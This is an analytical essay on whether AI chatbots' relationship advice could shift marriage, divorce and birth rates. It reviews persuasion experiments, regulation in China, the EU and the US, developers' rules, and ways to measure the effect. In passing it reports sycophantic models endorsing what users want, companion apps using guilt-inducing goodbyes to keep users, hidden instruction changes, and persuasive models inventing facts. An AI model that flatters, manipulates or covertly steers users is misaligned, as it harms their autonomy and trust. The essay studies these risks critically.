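Akbulut and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026. Tseng and Liang surveyed people who use AI for relationship advice and found that it can act as an interpreter, a therapist or an "executive", among other roles, each with its own benefits and risks. Ungless and Sastry reviewed press coverage and research on how people use AI in major life transitions such as breakups, and concluded that more research is needed on how models respond to distress. Neither study seems to have measured how many relationships ended because of AI.

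In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants felt that AI really helped them manage their relationships. One of them, Jimmy, repeatedly asked it what to do next while he pursued a woman, and felt that "it's thanks to AI that I'm even dating my girlfriend now". Another interviewee, Lisa, thought it had made her relationship neither better nor worse. Jimmy may be right, but he can't know what would have happened if he had asked a friend or relied on his own judgement.

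Those who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, because they had learned to communicate without it. If this is common, the heaviest users in a company's logs may not be those whose relationships AI has changed most.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial, gave some participants one session with a chatbot that challenged their beliefs about the breakup, while others only filled in questionnaires. The chatbot session reduced distress. All of the participants had already split up, so the trial can't show whether chatbots cause breakups. A less painful breakup might help someone start dating again sooner, or make it easier not to go back to their ex, but the trial studied distress rather than these effects.

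### Fortune-telling and timing

In China many people use assistants as fortune-tellers, typically by giving a date and time of birth and asking for a reading. Traditional fortune-tellers help families match couples and choose wedding dates, so readings from assistants might also influence marriage. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analysed 1,045 posts on two social media platforms and interviewed 20 users. Romance was the most common subject, at 27% of posts, while 25 posts (2%) were about having children.

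Almost no anecdote about AI and a breakup can show that the AI caused it. One married user, for example, posted that an AI had predicted a divorce, and asked what to do. People seldom ask for such a prediction when they are happily married. If the couple separates, friends may well blame the chatbot, but the doubts that led to the question could also have led to the divorce.

The interviews suggest that the readings seldom changed anyone's direction. Most users relied mainly on their own judgement, finances and families. Seventeen noticed that the model adapted its readings to their tone and hopes, and some liked this. When 17 people rated their confidence about some part of their future before and after a reading, their ratings shifted by an average of about 10 points out of 100.

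The readings sometimes affected when people acted. One user close to resigning stayed after the model advised against quitting in 2025. Another postponed a competition, and a third suspended an investment. Lin and colleagues think that in each case the advice reinforced an existing inclination and changed how quickly the user acted.

This evidence is weak, because it comes from 20 interviews and includes no examples about weddings or babies. But it is consistent with the cautious answers in the audits and with the tendency of sycophantic models to endorse what users already want. A couple who half want to wait another year before having a baby will probably wait if an assistant gives them sensible reasons to. The delay would usually change only the timing of births if they are 27, but it might mean one child fewer if they are 39.

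## Who could steer the advice, and what limits them

If an assistant's advice leans the same way with millions of couples, it matters why. The lean could be an unnoticed accident of training, a side effect of trying to keep customers, or a deliberate choice.

### How a lean gets in

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, which isn't a fair sample of family life. People post more often about a husband who lies than about one who treats them well, and the strangers who reply lose nothing by telling the poster to leave. A model trained on many such threads could learn to give the same advice. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, which can add another bias. If most raters were childless graduates in their twenties (an invented example), they might prefer answers that tell a woman of 36 she has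 plenty of time, even if neither they nor the developers wanted fewer births.

The pursuit of engagement also affects advice through users' ratings, because people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users heavily, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had probably contributed. Companies seeking engagement also shape other parts of the product, such as the chatbot's personality, its memory and the messages it sends to users who have been away.

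A company that wants users to return to its assistant has no particular interest in whether they marry, so the assistant mostly agrees with whatever they already want. A company that sells a companion chatbot has a reason to care, because a subscriber who falls in love with a person may cancel. There seems to be no public evidence that any company deliberately discourages its users from dating, but one that judges its product only by hours of use could unintentionally build a product that does.

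A developer can most easily bias a chatbot's advice on purpose through the written instructions attached to every conversation, which users don't normally see. The developer can change these for everyone in minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude. An instruction to mention the pleasures of parenthood slightly more often would be much harder to notice.

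### Musk's promise

In August 2025 Musk wrote on X that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", meaning it would overwhelm the part of the brain involved in emotion. But he predicted that it would increase the birth rate, and added: "Mark my words. Also, we’re gonna program it that way." Futurism, which quoted the post, said it was unclear whether xAI had programmed Grok to do anything like this.

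No one appears to have shown that xAI changed Grok's training, instructions or design to encourage births. After the South Africa episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's main instructions. That makes an explicit instruction to encourage births easier to find, but it doesn't show how Grok was trained. No one seems to have compared Grok's answers to the same questions about having children before and after the post.

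Musk has warned about low birth rates for years, so he may well have meant the post seriously. He also jokes a lot on X, and he didn't explain how the programming would work. The post is decent evidence that the owner of a large AI company likes the idea of using AI to raise births, but not that the company has used it this way or that anyone had a baby as a result.

### Can a developer make a model more persuasive?

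The best evidence on this comes from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people whom no model had tried to persuade.

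The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Additional shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Sending whichever candidate reply a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
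| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power (estimate) | +1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |

So instructions and training add to an effect that is already there. A developer can apparently also make an assistant much more persuasive without meaning to. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to improve GPT-4o's political arguments between those two versions, yet its updates raised the model's persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

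Steering the advice doesn't require a large company either. Choosing among candidate replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A church or a ministry of family affairs could afford to do this, but getting people to talk to its chatbot would probably be harder.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims look like a by-product of making so many claims. A developer who asked an assistant only to make the best case for having children might therefore get some invented statistics.

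A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had produced remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to 3 or 4 points.

Hause Lin, David Rand and other researchers found smaller effects before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. A commentary on the trial, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure, which people presumably held less firmly than their view of Trump, moved by more than 10 points.

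The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it is unclear whether the same would happen outside an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a newer field experiment, suggests that it might not, since hidden persuasion over a much longer period hardly changed people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues had already doubted that people would sit through long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot unless they were paid.

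That doubt applies less to marriage. Few people spend an evening debating rail nationalisation with ChatGPT, but someone whose wife has just moved out may talk to it for hours. The field result is a bit less reassuring about advice that people seek out than about politics.

### From an opinion to a birth

Changing an opinion is free and immediate, but a couple who want a baby need to agree with each other, conceive, and be able to pay for it. Either of them can change their mind for months before anything is irreversible. If more than half of the effect of advice is gone after a month, little may be left by the time it could influence a pregnancy, unless the advice continues.

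Conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which these conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effect is large, but signing a petition takes seconds and commits the signer to nothing.

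The same experiments produced no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. If they are generally uncorrelated, the chatbot that shifts opinions about parenthood the most won't necessarily have the largest effect on births. A chatbot might also get people to act without changing their opinions, for instance by helping a couple who already want a child to find a fertility clinic.

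Politics and family life may also differ in who is open to persuasion. In the election trial, a chatbot had little effect on people who already supported its candidate, partly because their support could not rise much further. In decisions about having children, people who already half want a child are probably the easiest to influence, and we can learn very little about them from an average shift in opinion.

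### China's rules on companion chatbots

China has gone furthest in limiting what companion chatbots may do. Its internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) and four other government bodies published Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction.

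Several of the rules bear directly on relationships:

- Companies may not cater to users so excessively that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer (Article 8).
- They may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their own interests (also Article 8).
- They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact (Article 10).
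- They may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18 (Article 14).
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must not obstruct users who want to leave (Articles 18 and 19).

The last of these would forbid the guilt-inducing goodbyes that an audit found in five of six major companion apps.

Many people have linked the rules to China's falling birth rate. Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (2026) does so in its headline, but its evidence is a quotation that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, gave to *The Wall Street Journal*. Sheehan thinks officials dislike many people having deep relationships with chatbots "that could take them out of the marriage market". He says officials also worry about addiction and dependency.

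Births are not a stated reason for China's rules on AI companions. The 32 articles, translated in full into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), don't mention births, marriage rates or population. Article 1 gives the aims as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. CGTN (2026) reported that an official cited concerns about mental well-being when the regulator presented the rules. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the December 2025 draft as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, comes no closer to the subject than a warning from experts about a broader decline in social connection.

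Sheehan could still be right about what officials think, since governments don't always list all their motives and China's population has been shrinking for four years. But the outright ban on virtual partners applies only to minors, and a government worried mainly about births would have more reason to ban them for people in their late twenties.

In practice, adults lost their AI companions too. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down user-created personas with about ten days' notice. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. It's unclear how many of them will now look for a human partner. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, pointed its users to another of its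 apps built around such personas, and many smaller apps carried on as before.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even if someone is seriously harmed. Regulators can do more by suspending a service, and app stores must check that companies have filed the required safety assessments. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects companies to stop trying to maximise engagement. That seems optimistic while their income depends on engagement.

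These rules restrain companies much more than they restrain the state. They also ban content that violates "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to those values. If officials decided that discouraging marriage violated those values, they could press companies to change the advice. There is no sign that they have done this, but nothing in the measures would prevent it.

### Europe and the United States

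The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025, but the ban is narrow. It covers only systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour was the objective or only the effect. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

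The ban could well apply if a companion app, to keep a lonely man as a customer, falsely told him that his new girlfriend was mocking him behind his back, and he left her and became severely depressed. It probably would not apply if an assistant mentioned the drawbacks of having children a little more often than the pleasures, and everything it said was true. There would be no obvious deception, and a court would struggle to say who had suffered significant harm. The ban probably would not cover a lean towards having children either, because very few judges would want to rule that the birth of a healthy child was a harm.

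This is a serious gap if the concern is national birth rates. The Act addresses harm to particular people, but a change in the birth rate could come from many small nudges, none of which provably harms anyone. The Act's preamble also allows common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising, so an openly labelled campaign for larger families would probably be legal.

American states have focused on protecting children and preventing suicide. California and New York require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human and to direct people in crisis to help. New laws in Oregon and Washington, in force from January 2027, restrict some manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. For adults, Just Security finds no American law comparable to China's general rule against encouraging dependence.

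### The developers' own rules

For most users of ChatGPT or Claude, the rules that matter most are therefore the ones the companies write themselves. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant viewpoints. OpenAI has also added a section on supporting users' ties to other people. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and treats any influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also notes that a model talking to so many people could affect society far more than one person with the same opinions.

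As written, these rules go further than the European ban because they cover even slight, truthful steering that harms no one. But they are goals for training, and research on sycophancy shows that models don't always meet them. Companies can also rewrite their own rules at any time. Even with a rule against steering, it can be unclear what counts as neutral. If a woman of 38 asks whether to wait two more years for a baby, mentioning declining fertility may sound like pressure, but leaving it out would omit the most important fact.

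### Could an AI openly encourage family life?

Some people would be glad if assistants encouraged their users to have children. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, a pronatalist writer, quotes a post on X claiming that ChatGPT is already winning young women over to having children. "If this works, it would be amazing," he writes. The post offers no evidence, and Hess expects AI to lower births overall, mainly by disrupting young people's jobs and offering them artificial companions.

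There is a reasonable case for allowing such steering. Governments pay people to have children and priests urge them to, and few would call either manipulation. In many rich countries people say they want more children than they end up having, so some encouragement would help them do what they already want. A Catholic couple might reasonably prefer an assistant that shares their view of marriage, as they might prefer a Catholic counsellor. Perfect neutrality may not be possible, since any answer has to put some considerations ahead of others.

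Critics can reply that a priest's parishioners know what he believes, while a person who asks a general-purpose assistant for advice expects it to serve only her interests and can't see the assistant's instructions. She could ask her sister for a second opinion, as she might after disagreeing with a priest, but her sister may be using the same assistant. A bias toward marriage and children that suits a couple who want a third child could also seriously harm a woman whose husband is violent or one who has never wanted children.

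Much of this disagreement goes away if users choose the bias themselves. An app that advertises itself as pro-family, or a setting that users can turn on and off, seems no worse than a magazine with a point of view. A hidden instruction in a general-purpose assistant is much harder to defend, even if everything the assistant says is true, because users can't allow for a bias they don't know about. So it would be far more acceptable for xAI to do what Musk described if it told Grok's users plainly than if it hid it from them. The same standard applies to a company that made its assistant discourage births for the sake of the climate.

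Labelling an assistant's purpose may not protect people much, since voters in the election trial knew what the chatbot was for and still changed their minds. What the assistant says also matters. It can tell a man of 40 who wants a family that waiting has risks, and give him the figures. But it is manipulating him if it claims without evidence that nearly everyone who waits regrets it, or keeps returning to the subject after he has asked it to stop, whether or not he chose a pro-family app. A developer could cross this line by accident, because models that try hard to persuade often get their facts wrong.

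## From individual advice to national rates

A lean in an assistant's advice, deliberate or not, would change a country's birth or divorce rate only if enough people asked for the advice and then chose differently because of it. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the size:

relative change in the rate = share who consult × average change in their chance × social multiplier

The share is the proportion of people facing a decision who talk to AI about it. The change in their chance is relative, so a 5% fall lowers a woman's chance of having a baby this year from 10% to 9.5%, not to 5%. The social multiplier accounts for friends and relatives who respond to what she does.

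Suppose 1,000 women are deciding whether to have a child, and each has a 10% chance of having one this year. Without AI, they would have 100 babies. If 100 of them consult an assistant, and its advice lowers their average chance by 5%, from 10% to 9.5%, those women have 9.5 babies instead of 10, and births in the whole group fall by 0.5%. With a multiplier of 1.25, a fair guess from the studies of siblings and colleagues, births fall by about 0.6%.

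In Brazil, Globo's soap operas lowered the yearly chance of a birth by about 6%. With the same 5% effect and 1.25 multiplier, about 96% of people facing the decision would have to consult AI to match that (6% / (5% × 1.25)). Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman explain in *The Social Multiplier* (2002) that estimates for whole areas already include people's influence on one another. The Brazilian figure is such an estimate, so the multiplier applies only to the AI effect.

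The comparison also shows that 5% is a generous assumption. Dividing Brazil's 6% by 1.25 gives a direct effect of 4.8% on the average woman in an area with Globo. The 5% figure for AI therefore means that consulting an assistant affects a woman's decision about as much as living within reach of Globo did.

### Other values, and American births

The share of people who consult chatbots about their personal lives is the easiest number to estimate. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them at least occasionally for personal support, such as talking through relationship problems. The respondents came from an online panel and used chatbots unusually often. About 68% used one weekly, compared with 35% in an Ipsos poll for the BBC. Applying the 31% to the Ipsos figure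 gives about 11% of British adults, close to the one in ten in the American polls.

The formula needs the share among people facing a particular decision, which could be higher or lower. Someone thinking of leaving a husband has more reason than most to ask for advice, but many people who ask for personal advice never ask about marriage or children. Women and younger adults were more likely to seek support in the British survey, so 30% seems possible for women in their early thirties.

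Nobody has a good estimate of how much conversational AI changes people's chance of marrying, divorcing or having a child on average, or even knows the direction of the change. Only 38% of the British respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat about personal relationships, compared with 90% for friends and family. People also seem to weigh the reasons they are given. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the justification was poor. An average change of 1% in one direction seems more plausible than 5%, but that is a guess.

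The multiplier probably lies between 1 and 1.67. Glaeser and colleagues estimated larger multipliers for crime, from 1.7 for American counties to 8.2 for the whole country, but they doubted these estimates, partly because similar people tend to live in the same places.

The table applies several combinations to the 3,606,400 American births in 2025 that Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, report:

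| Share who consult | Average change in chance | Multiplier | Change in the rate | American births a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.25 | 0.63% | 22,500 |
| 30% | 5% | 1.25 | 1.9% | 67,600 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.25 | 0.13% | 4,500 |
| 10% | 5% | 1 | 0.50% | 18,000 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.03% | 900 |
| 30% | 10% | 1.67 | 5.0% | 180,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 200, and the average change in chance accounts for more of that difference than the other two numbers do. Only the last row, which uses high values for all three numbers, comes close to the figure for Brazil.

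The formula also assumes that, before any advice, people who consult AI are as likely as everyone else to marry, divorce or have a child. If they are mostly undecided, and only half as likely as others to have a baby this year, the effect on births is roughly half what the formula gives. For divorce, the formula could underestimate the effect, because someone who asks an assistant about leaving may be closer to doing it than someone who only thinks about it.

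By coincidence, the 22,500 births in the first row almost equal the actual fall in American births between 2024 and 2025, which was 22,534. A change of that size is too large to be chance, since random variation in a count of 3.6 million is only about 1,900. But other causes could easily hide an effect that size. American births fell by an average of 2% a year from 2015 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

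Birth rates are harder to interpret than birth counts because they also depend on estimates of how many women there are. In *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025), the National Center for Health Statistics changed a provisional 1% rise in the 2024 rate to a 1% fall after using final birth records and new population data. That revision is larger than the effect in the first row.

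### Why following advice is not a persuasion rate

The British trial may seem to supply the missing number, since 75.6% of participants said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice. But economists who study advertising and elections use a stricter measure, the persuasion rate. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who receive it and would not have acted anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, write it like this:

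persuasion rate = 100 × (y<sub>T</sub> − y<sub>C</sub>) / (e<sub>T</sub> − e<sub>C</sub>) × 1 / (1 − y<sub>0</sub>)

Here y<sub>T</sub> and y<sub>C</sub> are the shares of the targeted group and a comparison group who take the step, and e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>C</sub> are the shares who receive the message. y<sub>0</sub> is the share who would take the step without any message.

In their example, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. The letters reach 10% of the targeted group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. Real campaigns usually have lower rates. In New Haven in 1998, the persuasion rate was about 16% for home visits by canvassers and 1% for cards sent by post. A conversation with an assistant is arguably more like the visit than the card, but voting takes much less commitment than having a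 child.

Putting the British trial's 75.6% and the hobby group's 59.5% into the formula gives about 40%, but that number is meaningless because the two groups reported on different steps.

The same share of people can follow advice whether it persuaded many of them or none. Suppose an assistant advises 100 husbands to talk to their wives about money, and 76 do. If 70 would have done so anyway, the advice persuaded 6 of the other 30, a persuasion rate of 20%. If 40 would have, it persuaded 36 of the other 60, a rate of 60%. If all 76 would have, it persuaded nobody.

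Even with a comparison group, the standard measure often overstates how many people a message persuades, according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*.

The same persuasion rate can also affect births very differently depending on whether women are persuaded to have a baby or not to have one. Suppose 1,000 women each have a 10% chance of having a baby this year, so about 100 would have one. Persuading 1% of those 100 not to would mean one fewer birth, while persuading 1% of the other 900 to have one would mean nine more. But many of those 900 have no partner, don't want a child or have just had one, so few of them are likely to be persuaded by a conversation.

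### Many friends and a few models

Friends and relatives give far more advice about family life than assistants do, but much of it cancels out. One mother wants grandchildren, while another wants her daughter to finish her degree first. Suppose a million people each consult a different friend, and each friend raises or lowers the person's chance of having a child by 5%, at random. The average change is typically about 0.005% (5% divided by the square root of a million). If they all instead consult an assistant that lowers each person's chance by 1%, the average change is 200 times as large.

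Real friends are less independent than that. People in one country tend to share ideas about the right age to marry, and the shared part of their advice does not cancel. Using several assistants would restore some variety, but only if the assistants make different mistakes. A standard formula shows how much variety remains:

effective number of independent advisers = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of advisers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average ρ was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent advisers, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports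 that ten copies of a single model forecast only about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters.

Better models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

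These studies tested forecasts and exam questions, so they don't show that assistants lean the same way on marriage or children. Assistants can also agree because the advice is good, as when they all urge a woman whose husband beats her to get help. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models.

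A shared lean also changes the rate only if it differs from the advice people would otherwise have had. In Spiro's data, human forecasters made much the same pattern of errors before ChatGPT was released as the models made later, which suggests that the models learned it from people. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only five subject areas. If assistants have likewise learned from people to recommend a secure job before a baby, a woman who asks ChatGPT instead of her sister may get the same advice.

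Spiro also found no sign that the models had influenced people's forecasts after ChatGPT's release. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The people were also skilled forecasters who did better than the models, so they may have been harder to influence than someone upset after an argument with her husband.

### When the rate stays flat

The average change in the formula is a net figure, so it can be zero even if advice affects many people. Suppose a million married people ask assistants about their marriages, and 100,000 of them would have divorced this year without the advice. The advice leads 10,000 of those 100,000 to stay married and 10,000 of the others to divorce. There are still 100,000 divorces, but the advice has changed 20,000 decisions and the lives of the spouses and children involved.

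Sycophancy encourages both wives who want to leave and wives who want to try again. These effects could offset each other, so a bias common to every model might barely change the divorce rate.

An unchanged divorce rate does not show that the advice is harmless. Assistants might be helping some women leave violent husbands and helping other couples stay together through a bad year. But the rate could also stay the same if they were persuading the women to stay and the other couples to divorce.

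### Delay, fading and other limits

Small delays can lower the birth rate for a while. If the average age at which women give birth rises by a tenth of a year during one year, about a tenth of that year's births move into the next. For births to fall by 0.625%, the average age would have to rise by 0.00625 years, or just over two days. This would happen if one couple in 160 waited an extra year. If the average age kept rising by two days every year, births would stay 0.6% lower, even if every woman eventually had as many children as before. The rate would recover once the age stopped rising.

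American birth rates for 2025 changed mostly because the estimated number of women in each age group changed, not because of such a delay. Hamilton and colleagues report that the birth rate fell by about 4% among women aged 25 to 29 and rose by nearly 3% among those aged 30 to 34. But the number of births fell by only 0.4% in the younger group and hardly changed in the older one, while the estimated number of women rose by about 4% in the younger group and fell by nearly 3% in the older one.

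The effect of advice may also fade before people act on it. In the British experiments on political persuasion, about 40% of one model's effect remained after a month. If the same were true of advice about children, an initial change of 5% would shrink to 2%, and the birth rate would fall by 0.25%, or about 9,000 American births, instead of 0.6%. Any change in births would also take time to appear. The demographer Karen Guzzo told ScienceAlert that most babies born in 2025 would have been conceived in 2024. She also expected births to fall in 2025 because they depend heavily on economic conditions.

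Many people can't act on the advice. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say that Americans are marrying later and worry about having the money and health insurance to raise children. A couple in a one-bedroom flat may agree with everything an assistant says about having a second child and still not have room for one. If half of the people who consult AI can't act on its advice, the other half's chance of marrying, divorcing or having a child has to change by 10% to produce an average change of 5%.

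Some changes are easier to bring about than others because two people usually have to agree to marry or try for a baby, while one can often refuse a baby or end a marriage alone. An assistant that makes a wife keener on a third child may have no effect if her husband doesn't want one, but making her less keen may be enough to stop the couple from trying.

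## How the influence of AI could be measured

No published experiment appears to have tracked chatbot users through birth, marriage or divorce records. Such an experiment is possible but would need far more people than past chatbot trials. Smaller studies can answer parts of the question. Companies and regulators have also created some natural experiments by changing or blocking popular chatbots.

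### Inviting people at random

The strongest practical choice is an encouragement design, which randomly invites some people to use a product and compares everyone invited with everyone not invited. Researchers could randomly select half of a large group of adults aged 25 to 40, offer them a good assistant free for a year, and suggest trying it for personal questions. A statistics office would then count the births, marriages and divorces in both halves over the following years.

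If a randomly chosen half of a study's participants are offered an AI assistant, researchers should compare births among everyone invited, including those who never open it, with births among everyone else. People who accept the offer may be lonelier or closer to a decision than those who ignore it, but the two halves differ only by chance before the offer. To estimate the effect on people who used the assistant because of the offer, researchers divide the difference in births by the difference in use. If the offer raises use by 20 percentage points and lowers the yearly chance of a birth by 0.1 percentage points, using the assistant lowers that chance by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 percentage points for those people.

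This calculation is wrong if the offer affects births other than through use of the assistant, for instance if a letter about personal questions gets a couple talking. It also leaves out people who would have used an assistant without the offer, who are probably the heaviest users.

Official registers would solve the problem of participants dropping out of long surveys. Galasso's Italian survey lost most of its participants over six years, and in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users remained after about a year. Population registers in Norway and the Netherlands record a birth whether or not the mother answers a questionnaire.

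### Paying people to stop

As assistants spread, researchers will find fewer non-users to recruit, but they can pay existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw people in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended.

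Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. So an assistant may reduce contact with other people even if nobody treats it as a friend.

The evidence for this is still thin. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, and participants knew which group they were in when they rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of about $6. Seeing more people for two weeks also does not show that anyone found a partner.

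### How many people it would take

A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the chance of the event without the influence, and d is the difference the study should be able to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Suppose 9% of the women would have a baby in a given year without the assistant, and the assistant lowers that chance by 6%, about as much as Globo's soap operas did in Brazil. The chance falls to 8.46%, so the difference, d, is 0.0054, and the study needs 16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.0054², or about 45,000 women per group.

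That would be enough only if everyone invited used the assistant and nobody else did. If the invitation raises use by just 20 points, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth. Because the formula squares d, the number needed rises 25-fold, to about 1.1 million per group. The same rule gives these numbers for other outcomes:

| Event | Effect on users | People per group, if only those invited use it | People per group, if the invitation raises use by 20 points |
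|---|---|---|---|
| Birth within a year (9%) | 6% | 45,000 | 1.1 million |
| Birth within a year (9%) | 1% | 1.6 million | 40 million |
| At least one birth within five years (38%) | 6% every year | 11,000 | 270,000 |
| Separation within a year (1%) | 6% | 440,000 | 11 million |

An effect of 1% is more plausible than one of 6%, but the second row shows that an encouragement design could hardly detect it. The study would need two groups of 40 million women, which together would be about as many as all the women of childbearing age in the United States.

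Following people for longer helps a good deal and makes it easier to tell postponed births from births that never happen. But the five-year figures assume that the effect lasts and that the uninvited half doesn't start using assistants in the meantime. Recruiting women who already want a baby soon would also help. If 20% of them would have one within a year, 18,000 per group would be enough to detect a 6% effect with full use.

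Paying people to stop using conversational AI changes use much more than an invitation does, but it is expensive. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those who finished in the two-week group had followed the rule fully. If payments could maintain an 80-percentage-point difference in use for a year, a trial with about 70,000 people per group could detect a 6% effect on births. Paying one group at the Zhao trial's rate of $40 a week would cost about $146 million.

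### Experiments inside a company

An AI company already has enough users to run a randomized trial. It could randomly vary how its model answers relationship questions. Before giving advice, one version would ask what the user's partner would say, while the other would answer as usual. Everyone in both groups would already be using the assistant, so the trial wouldn't depend on invitations persuading people to use it.

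This design would show whether changing the advice changes what couples do, the most important question for deliberate steering. It wouldn't show whether assistants as a whole raise or lower births, because every group would have one. The effects of two sensible versions would also probably differ by much less than 6%, so even a large company might not detect a difference.

A company that gave users different versions of its assistant to compare their effects would not know which users went on to have a baby. It could guess from later questions about nappies and nurseries, but a version that made people chat more would then appear to raise births. The company would need to link its users to birth registers, or at least survey them. If husbands and wives got different versions, they might tell each other what the assistant had said, which would make the groups more alike. Assigning each town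 a single version would reduce this problem and capture friends' influence on one another, but the study would need more people.

Google DeepMind's five-day trial shows that a large company is willing to randomise relationship advice. In that trial, Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes and conversations, but not what later happened to the relationships.

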